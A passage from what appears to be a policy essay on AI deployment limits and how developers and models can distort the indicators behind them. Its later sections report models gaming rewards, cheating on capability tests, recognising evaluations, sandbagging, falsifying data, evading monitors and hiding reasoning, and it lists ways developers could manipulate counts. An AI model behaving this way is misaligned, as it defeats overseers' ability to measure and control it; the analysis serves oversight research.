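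OpenAI's proposed capability cap has a kind of release rule, since better evidence of safety would permit more capable models, but most of the other parts are missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Because the proposal limits only capability, it also would not restrict an existing model whose incidents doubled.

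Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down improving capabilities until risk prevention can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about law and calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of progress. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

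The speed limit is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of its successors. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it starts building the next. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day version, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

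A fixed waiting period is easy to obey and check, and it doesn't depend on a test that a model might pass by luck. But it ends on schedule whatever researchers find, unless the agency extends it. If the agency listed findings that would trigger an extension, such as a fall in the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors detect, the waiting period would work more like an indicator-driven limit. Without such a list, an extension is a discretionary pause, and the agency will face the usual pressure to let companies proceed. The starting condition is also vague, because somebody has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last.

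Amodei would also let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for these thresholds, Diario TI notes, and leaves them to a qualified agency. That may be wise, because fixed numbers can become outdated. David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, objects that model legislation Anthropic has circulated defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, InfoQ reports. Today's leading models use about 10^27, by his estimate, and the laws in California and New York start at 10^26. He sees this as an attempt to burden smaller competitors with costs that only large companies can afford. By his figures, a threshold that once covered only the largest models would now cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's leading ones.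 A statute with fixed numbers therefore needs a procedure for updating them, which brings back some discretion.

The condition for ending the training delay is looser. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it judges in January that its safety and security improvements are insufficient. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and plans to move more than 100 others, so it is doing more than waiting. But Anthropic itself will decide what counts as "insufficient", after seeing its own progress and its competitors' releases.

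| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule would limit | How capable new models may become | Use of new models to build their successors; training and deployment of unsafe models |
| Numbers | None for the first limit | 60 to 90 days; no capability values |
| Who would enforce it | Not specified | Government agencies, under law |
| When it would loosen | As safety methods and human abilities improve | When the period ends, or when safeguards match capabilities |
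| Already in force | No limit of this kind | A 14-day trial and a delay to one training run |

Amodei's plan deals better with the problem of compliance because he wants to make it compulsory, as in aviation or medicine. Both plans address the disadvantage of tightening alone by asking that competitors face the same rules. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. But Business Standard points out that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor, and governments would still have to settle whether the rules apply across borders. The mackerel dispute, by contrast, involved a handful of governments that already agreed on what to measure.

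Some critics think neither plan goes far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban gives officials less room to back down than a threshold does, though they would still have to decide which systems it covers. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts they will be effective, because a company could easily satisfy the wording of the requirement while ignoring its spirit.

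Liability could make a developer more willing to tighten a limit, but it doesn't establish when the limit should tighten. If courts made the coding agent's developer pay for all the harm in the earlier example, it would lose $33,000 a day by leaving the limit alone and only $10,000 by tightening it. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation, and he would not let compliance with an AI law shield a company that failed to take reasonable care. California has already sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But lawsuits are slow, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Liability also works only for harm that somebody can trace to the developer, so while it encourages care, it also gives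 the developer a reason to avoid monitoring its agents closely.

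## When the developer can influence the indicator

A developer that loses money when a limit tightens usually also produces the readings that tighten it. It defines what counts as an unauthorised action, runs the monitors and reports the count. Suppose the coding agent's true rate is 4 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks, which allows 2 hours 40 minutes of unattended use. A recorded rate of 2 would allow the full 8 hours. The developer could lower the recorded rate by repairing the agent, but it could also do so through several cheaper changes to how it measures the rate.

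### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. People now usually put it more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

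"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls the simplest variant regressional. A reading is the true value plus some noise, so anyone who picks the best reading also picks lucky noise. Suppose a developer has ten versions of the coding agent, each with the normal average of 14 unauthorised actions a week, and releases the one with the lowest count in a week's trial. That count will be about 8.6 on average, but after release the agent's average will be 14 again. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, even when nobody cheats.

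In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Most of the agent's unauthorised actions might be careless ones, such as deleting the wrong folder. If the developer trains the agent out of these until the rate drops from 1 to 0.1, the remaining actions may be mostly ones where the agent deliberately worked around a restriction. Each would be more dangerous than the average action was before, so the risk would fall by much less than 90 percent.

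The causal variant occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was meant to indicate. The developer could block the command that deletes files outside a project. This prevents those deletions, but an agent that misunderstands its permissions will still make mistakes elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from training, where a reward model scores answers in place of human raters. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length, and training for higher scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

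The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. A regulator wants less harm, while the developer wants longer hours and knows which number the regulator will look at. The developer might move its riskiest customers to a second product whose actions don't count toward that number. A developer can run into the other three variants while honestly trying to improve its agent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the gap is very large. Optimizing hard for the measure may merely stop helping, but if the gap has a long tail, it can make things worse. For a deployment limit, the worrying case is a change by the developer that slightly improves the indicator and hides a catastrophe.

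### Five ways to improve a reading without reducing risk

| What the developer does | Example for the coding agent | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the definition | Stops counting deletions that customers can undo | A recount under the old definition |
| Chooses what to test, or when | Reports the best of several trial weeks | A public register of every trial |
| Trains on the test | Drills the agent on the cases that testers use | New cases |
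| Under-reports | Leaves confirmed actions out of the count | Records that somebody else keeps |
| Looks less hard | Reviews fewer alerts | Planted actions that the monitors miss |

Of these methods, only under-reporting requires the developer to lie. The others can look like ordinary management, and sometimes they are. For instance, a developer may have good reason to stop counting trivial deletions, though this has the same effect as moving the reference points after a bad reading.

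A developer that chooses which week to report can greatly raise its chance of keeping the full 8 hours, even if every figure it reports is accurate. If the agent's true rate is 2.5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks, it averages 35 in a week of 1.4 million tasks. A single trial week has a 13 percent chance of having 28 or fewer, which is low enough to keep the 8 hours. If the developer may run five trial weeks and report the best, the chance rises to 51 percent, or 76 percent with ten.

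### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few developers had tested many versions privately and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

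The researchers secretly entered the same model twice to see how much luck could affect its score. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine other models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the identical entries overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer exploits noise when it tests many versions and keeps the best. Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. The paper's simulations used an arbitrary spread between versions, and its stated gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new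 votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons, and an 11-point lead about 52 percent.

Both sides had an interest in the answer. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on the site, and the site depends on developers for models. Arena also said that the policy favoured nobody, because any developer could test several versions.

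The Llama 4 case is less uncertain. Meta gave Arena a version customised to please human voters, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that Meta had released.

The policy has since changed, but less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Under rules dated September 2025, LMArena (2025), as the operator then called itself, marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions privately, and only they see the results for the ones they don't release.

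Collecting new votes after a model's release is a good way to correct a score that was high by luck. A deployment limit could do something similar by discarding the readings that a developer used to choose a version. New votes don't correct for training on the test, however. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this test, unlike its own site, uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Safety tests often use fixed prompts and AI judges too, so the finding may matter more for them than for Arena.

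### Southern bluefin tuna

The developers' scores in the Arena case were at least real. The southern bluefin tuna fishery shows what happens to a harvest control rule when its data are false. The fish is long-lived and expensive, and most of the catch goes to Japan for sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand began limiting catches in the 1980s, and in 1989 they roughly halved the total. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) notes that the limit first restricted the Japanese longline fleet that year. The fleet's logbooks supplied the main index of the stock.

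There were warnings for years. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in an area that Japan had closed to fishing, and identified 40 as Japanese. The international commission for the stock, the CCSBT, did little to improve its monitoring. In the late 1990s somebody noticed that Japanese markets seemed to sell more of the tuna than the countries were allowed to catch, but the scientists who presented an analysis withdrew it over doubts about the market data.

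An independent panel reviewed the market records in 2006 and found a gap of about 178,000 tonnes between sales and reported catches from 1985 to 2005. The panel couldn't agree on the details, because some fish pass through more than one market, others bypass the markets, and frozen tuna can go unsold for years. It also couldn't determine who had caught the missing fish, according to the New Zealand government's *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*. Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch in 2005, and the commission cut its allocation by about half. In *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006), an Australian fisheries manager accused Japan of stealing $2 billion worth of fish.

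Because of the hidden catch, scientists had underestimated how many fish the fleet removed and misjudged how much fishing the stock could withstand. They also could no longer trust the catch rate. If boats had hidden fish caught during reported trips, the logbooks understated the catch per hook, and a change in reporting could look like a change in the stock. A boat that reports half its catch one year and all of it the next appears to have found twice as many fish. The commission's scientists thought it most realistic that 25 to 75 percent of the hidden catch came from reported trips. That range is too wide to correct the catch rate with confidence. CCSBT's *Report on Biology, Stock Status and Management of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2006) records that they explored several alternative catch histories instead.

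Observers on board had not exposed any of this. Polacheck and Davies compared catch rates from boats with and without observers and found little difference. The boats may have reported honestly in the places and months that observers covered, and caught the hidden fish at other places or times. No more than 36 percent of the registered boats' available fishing days fell within the official season, so they had plenty of time to fish outside it. They could also have logged southern bluefin as bigeye tuna, which looks similar once frozen and gutted.

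The commission's scientists spent 2002 to 2005 designing and simulating a harvest control rule. The commission accepted the rule in principle and was about to adopt it. The revelations destroyed confidence that the rule would work, according to *Salvaged pearls*, a retrospective on the attempt, and the commission never put it into effect.

The rule the commission eventually adopted in 2011 combined the fleet's catch rate with an aerial survey, in which spotters in aircraft counted schools of young tuna off southern Australia. In 2019 a new rule replaced the aerial survey with two genetic methods. In gene tagging, scientists take tissue from young fish, release the fish, and look for the same DNA among fish caught a year later. If they release 5,000 fish, later test 10,000 and find 25 matches (illustrative numbers), the population is about 5,000 × 10,000 ÷ 25, or 2 million. In close-kin analysis,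 they count how often a young fish's parent turns up among sampled adults, which happens less often when there are more adults in the population.

Scientists still need tissue from the catch, but they don't need the fleet to count honestly. The rule still uses the catch rate as one of several indices. The total catch fell to about 9,500 tonnes in 2011 and has since risen to about 17,300 under the new rules.

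### Volkswagen and the price of concealment

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel and applied the full pollution controls only when the car seemed to be on a test bench. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

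An AI developer could do the same by recognising evaluators' accounts and serving them a more cautious version of the agent. Whether a company would be tempted depends on what it stands to gain. Concealment pays if

g > p × F

where g is the gain from the looser limit, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. With a gain of $200 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. If the authorities also take back the gain whenever they catch the company, $1.8 billion is enough.

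Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect or misleading information, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of $2 billion is possible only for a company with a turnover of at least about $67 billion. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would face at most $600 million, and concealment would be profitable unless the chance of detection was above one in three. The maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing fast. A developer that misreports under a purely voluntary limit may not have broken the Act.

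Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties in 2017, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion in total. The risk of such costs didn't deter the company, presumably because its engineers and managers expected nobody to find out. The formula also treats a company as one person, whereas the manager who hides a bad figure may have collected a bonus and left before anyone discovers it. So it is usually better to raise the chance of detection, p, than the penalty, F. At a 50 percent chance of detection, a penalty of just over $400 million would be enough in the example.

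### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can open ordinary customer accounts and record what an AI agent does, much as the West Virginia researchers took their own measurements of cars. They could also plant unauthorised actions, as testers do to measure the monitors' detection rate, and check how many appear in the developer's records. The developer couldn't hide only the real ones unless it could tell them apart from the planted ones.

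This works only for products on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally. Those risks depend heavily on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't see through a customer account.

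### Embedded evaluators since the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". By late November both companies had started to do so, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it may do | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with nearly the same access as the company's own risk team | Other risks, such as biology, fall to other evaluators |
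| Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation led by its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays it, and the two run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert controls | OpenAI chooses the staff they can talk to and may withhold information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
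| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments centred on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its findings on the company, and 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over them. Accenture is a weaker choice. In an open letter cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

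OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have access to some source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than outsiders usually get but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes, rightly it seems, that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

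OpenAI may remove confidential information before the assessors publish. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one protection against misuse of that power, which is Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should then at least learn that something is missing. Similarly, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered internal models at four companies, stated whether redactions had affected its conclusions. When Anthropic planned changes to a risk report, METR (2026) published its reviews both before and after them, with a list of the differences.

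Assessors also have limited time. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A weekly indicator needs somebody to check it every week, but none of the assessors has announced that it will certify a running count, and a four-month pilot or a six-week review ends before a limit has gone through many cycles. Embedded evaluators are still the most promising remedy so far, because they could see the developer narrow a definition or cut a monitor's budget, which outsiders can't.

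### Audits, whistleblowers and independent records

An embedded evaluator or a regulator could audit the count at random. Sampling from all tasks is inefficient because unauthorised actions are rare. In a week with 56 of them, a random 5 percent of tasks would contain about three. Sampling the alerts that the developer dismissed as harmless works better. If the developer dismissed 1,000 alerts and 28 were really unauthorised actions, an auditor who examines 100 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the audit takes place in one randomly chosen quarter out of four, and a single case leads to the full penalty, the chance of detection is about 24 percent and the penalty needed in the earlier example falls from $2 billion to about $840 million. One case might be an honest mistake, though, so a fair auditor would want several. An audit of alerts would also miss actions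 that raised no alert because the developer had switched off the monitor.

Employees know about decisions that leave no trace in the records. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, but a developer's decision to narrow its definition of an unauthorised action may not seem catastrophic enough to qualify. Staff may also doubt that the protection works. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on staff to point out what they have overlooked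 will learn less.

Using several indicators makes manipulation harder, provided they come from different sources, since six counts from the same logs can all be wrong together. The tuna fraud came to light because auction houses kept sales records for their own purposes. For the coding agent, comparable records might be customers' refund claims, insurers' payouts, and reports from companies whose systems the agent entered. These records are noisy and slow, so they are more useful for exposing a false count than for setting the hours each week. If counts fall while claims rise over a long period, that should prompt an investigation.

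Rewards can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise make, but they can also encourage people to cause the failures they report. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. If a developer paid customers $1,000 for each unauthorised action they reported, some would write instructions designed to provoke one. The developer could instead pay only for the first report of each new kind of failure, which would leave less to gain from provoking the same kind again.

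### Do automatic penalties discourage honest reporting?

A rule that tightens limits whenever the developer reports bad news gives the developer a reason to find less of it. Engineers may hesitate to log a doubtful case if doing so could cut customers' unattended use by an hour. On this view, a developer that faces no automatic consequences would investigate more freely and share more of what it finds.

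Aviation offers a partial answer to this objection. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for incidents that developers report promptly and fine only those who conceal them. But it can't also waive the tighter limit, because customers would then go on running an agent known to be misbehaving. A developer may lose more from that limit than from a fine, so it may still have a reason to hide incidents.

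The rule can make hiding an incident worse for the developer than reporting it. Suppose an incident counts once if the developer reports it within two days, but k times if outsiders discover it first. If outsiders discover a tenth of hidden incidents, hiding one adds k ÷ 10 to the expected count, so k must exceed 10 for reporting to be the better choice. A multiplier that high would severely penalize a developer for an incident it had honestly missed. If better outside measurement exposed half of all hidden incidents, k would only need to exceed 2.

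A small first cut also helps here. The start is hardest because a developer that has counted only half its unauthorised actions would see its reading double if it began counting honestly. Before the limit takes effect, a regulator could allow a period of perhaps three months for developers to correct their past figures without being fined. Developers would have to accept outside checks during those months, or some would use the time to establish a low baseline.

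## When the AI system can influence the indicator

A developer that counts honestly and admits outside auditors can still get a false reading, because an AI agent may behave differently when it is being measured. Fisheries don't really have this problem. Some fish swim away from a noisy research vessel, but they do so whether or not a quota depends on the count, so scientists can estimate the effect and correct for it. If an agent's response to being measured changes with each new model, there is no stable correction.

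An agent can distort a reading in three ways, which demand very different things of it.

| What happens | What it requires of the model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours behaviour that scores well | Nothing beyond ordinary training; no awareness or intent | Strong |
| The model recognises a test and behaves differently | The ability to tell tests from real use, and a tendency to act on the difference | Strong for the ability, moderate for the tendency |
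| The model deliberately hides an ability or an action | A reason to hide it, and enough control over its answers and reasoning not to give itself away | Strong for models told or trained to do it, weak for models acting unprompted |

### Training that rewards good scores

Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that only looks good to the scorer, so Goodhart's law applies to agents as well as to developers. In 2025 OpenAI described an agent that learned to write code by trying to pass automated tests. It found two ways to earn the reward without doing the work properly, and these affected nearly all of its training environments.

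The coding agent's indicator could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent takes 100 unauthorised actions, monitors detect 80, and the developer penalises those 80 in training. If this removes 90 percent of the detectable actions and none of the others, 8 detectable and 20 undetectable actions remain. The recorded count has fallen by 90 percent and the true count by 72 percent, and monitors now detect only 29 percent of the agent's unauthorised actions. A developer that still assumed a detection rate of 80 percent would estimate 10 unauthorised actions when there were 28.

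Scores on capability tests have the same problem. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR counts as cheating any attempt in which a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time horizon estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

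| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

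If a developer had promised to restrict any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been unrestricted under the standard method but restricted under the other two. The developer therefore has to decide how to score cheating when it defines the indicator, before seeing the results. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more looks less capable and may get a looser limit. A developer could avoid this by treating the rate of cheating as a separate indicator.

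### Recognising a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

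Li and colleagues asked outright, so they measured an ability that a model may never use unprompted. Other researchers look for unprompted signs of evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in a study published in September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, gives some of the results. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent in an early version of one model to 20.6 percent in a late version from the same long training run. Some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 behave better also at least doubled its awareness of being tested.

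In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training for capability went on, in safety tests, capability tests and games. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 Apollo had seen Astra mention that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 percent of samples at the same high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence for or against the model being well aligned.

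A model that recognises a test distorts the indicator only if it acts on that recognition. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving. Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly suspected this, the 60 attacks overstate the danger, but AISI could not yet tell whether that was so.

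### Hiding an ability or an action

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could defeat any limit that tightens when a model passes a dangerous-capability test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks meant to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

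Five models are too few to give an error rate, and the first team designed them to be hard to catch. But training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for setting a limit, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

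OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its actions. When told to, Astra underperformed without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. It also carried out some sabotage tasks, in an isolated copy of OpenAI's systems, without triggering the alert that pages the security team. However, a highly sensitive monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions missed almost nothing. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could manage.

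There is less evidence of models hiding things unprompted. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a human asked about them. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew one was there.

### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

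OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor's score combines the share of real cases it caught with the share of other cases it correctly ruled out. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that gets 90 percent on each scores 0.81.

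A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, largely because Astra wrote less and left out the evidence. A monitor that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra. A monitor that saw only actions did better, but in one of the tests this was because Astra was less skilled at hiding a violation, and OpenAI saw no sign that it was less intent on hiding it. A monitorability score can therefore improve even when a model is no less inclined to hide violations.

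OpenAI also tested whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning in this way might also be able to leave evidence of misbehavior out of it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent.

Not long before, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had argued that models' lack of control over their chains of thought was a safeguard. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

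Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor that relied on the chain of thought flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught 80 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but only 37 percent of Astra's, the true rates would be about equal. Detection probably did not fall that far, and Astra also did better in tests that judge actions alone. But some of the apparent improvement may come from reasoning that reveals less.

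### What a passed test is worth

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an update has made the coding agent worse, and the developer runs a safety test to find out. A sound agent passes 95 percent of the time. If q is the chance that a worsened agent passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(worse, given a pass) = 0.2 × q / (0.2 × q + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Chance that a worsened agent passes | Chance the agent is worse after a pass | After a fail |
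|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

If worsened agents pass the test 10 percent of the time, a single pass is nearly conclusive evidence that an agent is sound. If they pass 80 percent of the time, a pass barely changes the developer's estimate. If they pass 95 percent of the time, the test is useless because sound agents pass just as often.

If an agent can recognise tests, q, the chance that a worsened agent passes, could be much higher. Suppose a worsened agent always passes when it recognises the test and passes 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. Astra mentioned being tested about half the time at Apollo's highest setting. If the worsened agent recognises tests at that rate, q is 55 percent, and an agent that passes still has a 13 percent chance of being worse.

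Repeating a weak test only partly makes up for its weakness. With q at 80 percent, the developer would need about 13 passes in a row to reduce the chance to 2.6 percent, and about half of all sound agents would fail at least one of those tests. These figures also hold only if the tests are independent. An agent that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so 13 passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

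### Are the reported cases artificial?

A sceptic can point out that most of the alarming results come from contrived situations. The models that sandbagged in Taylor and colleagues' study had been trained to do so. OpenAI states that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that notices that a test is unrealistic is also correct.

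*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of the work on metagaming, questions whether the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya claim. One transcript records o3's response to a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances, so it is unsurprising that o3 thinks about its circumstances there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't regard such reasoning as harmful in itself, only as a prerequisite for getting around monitoring.

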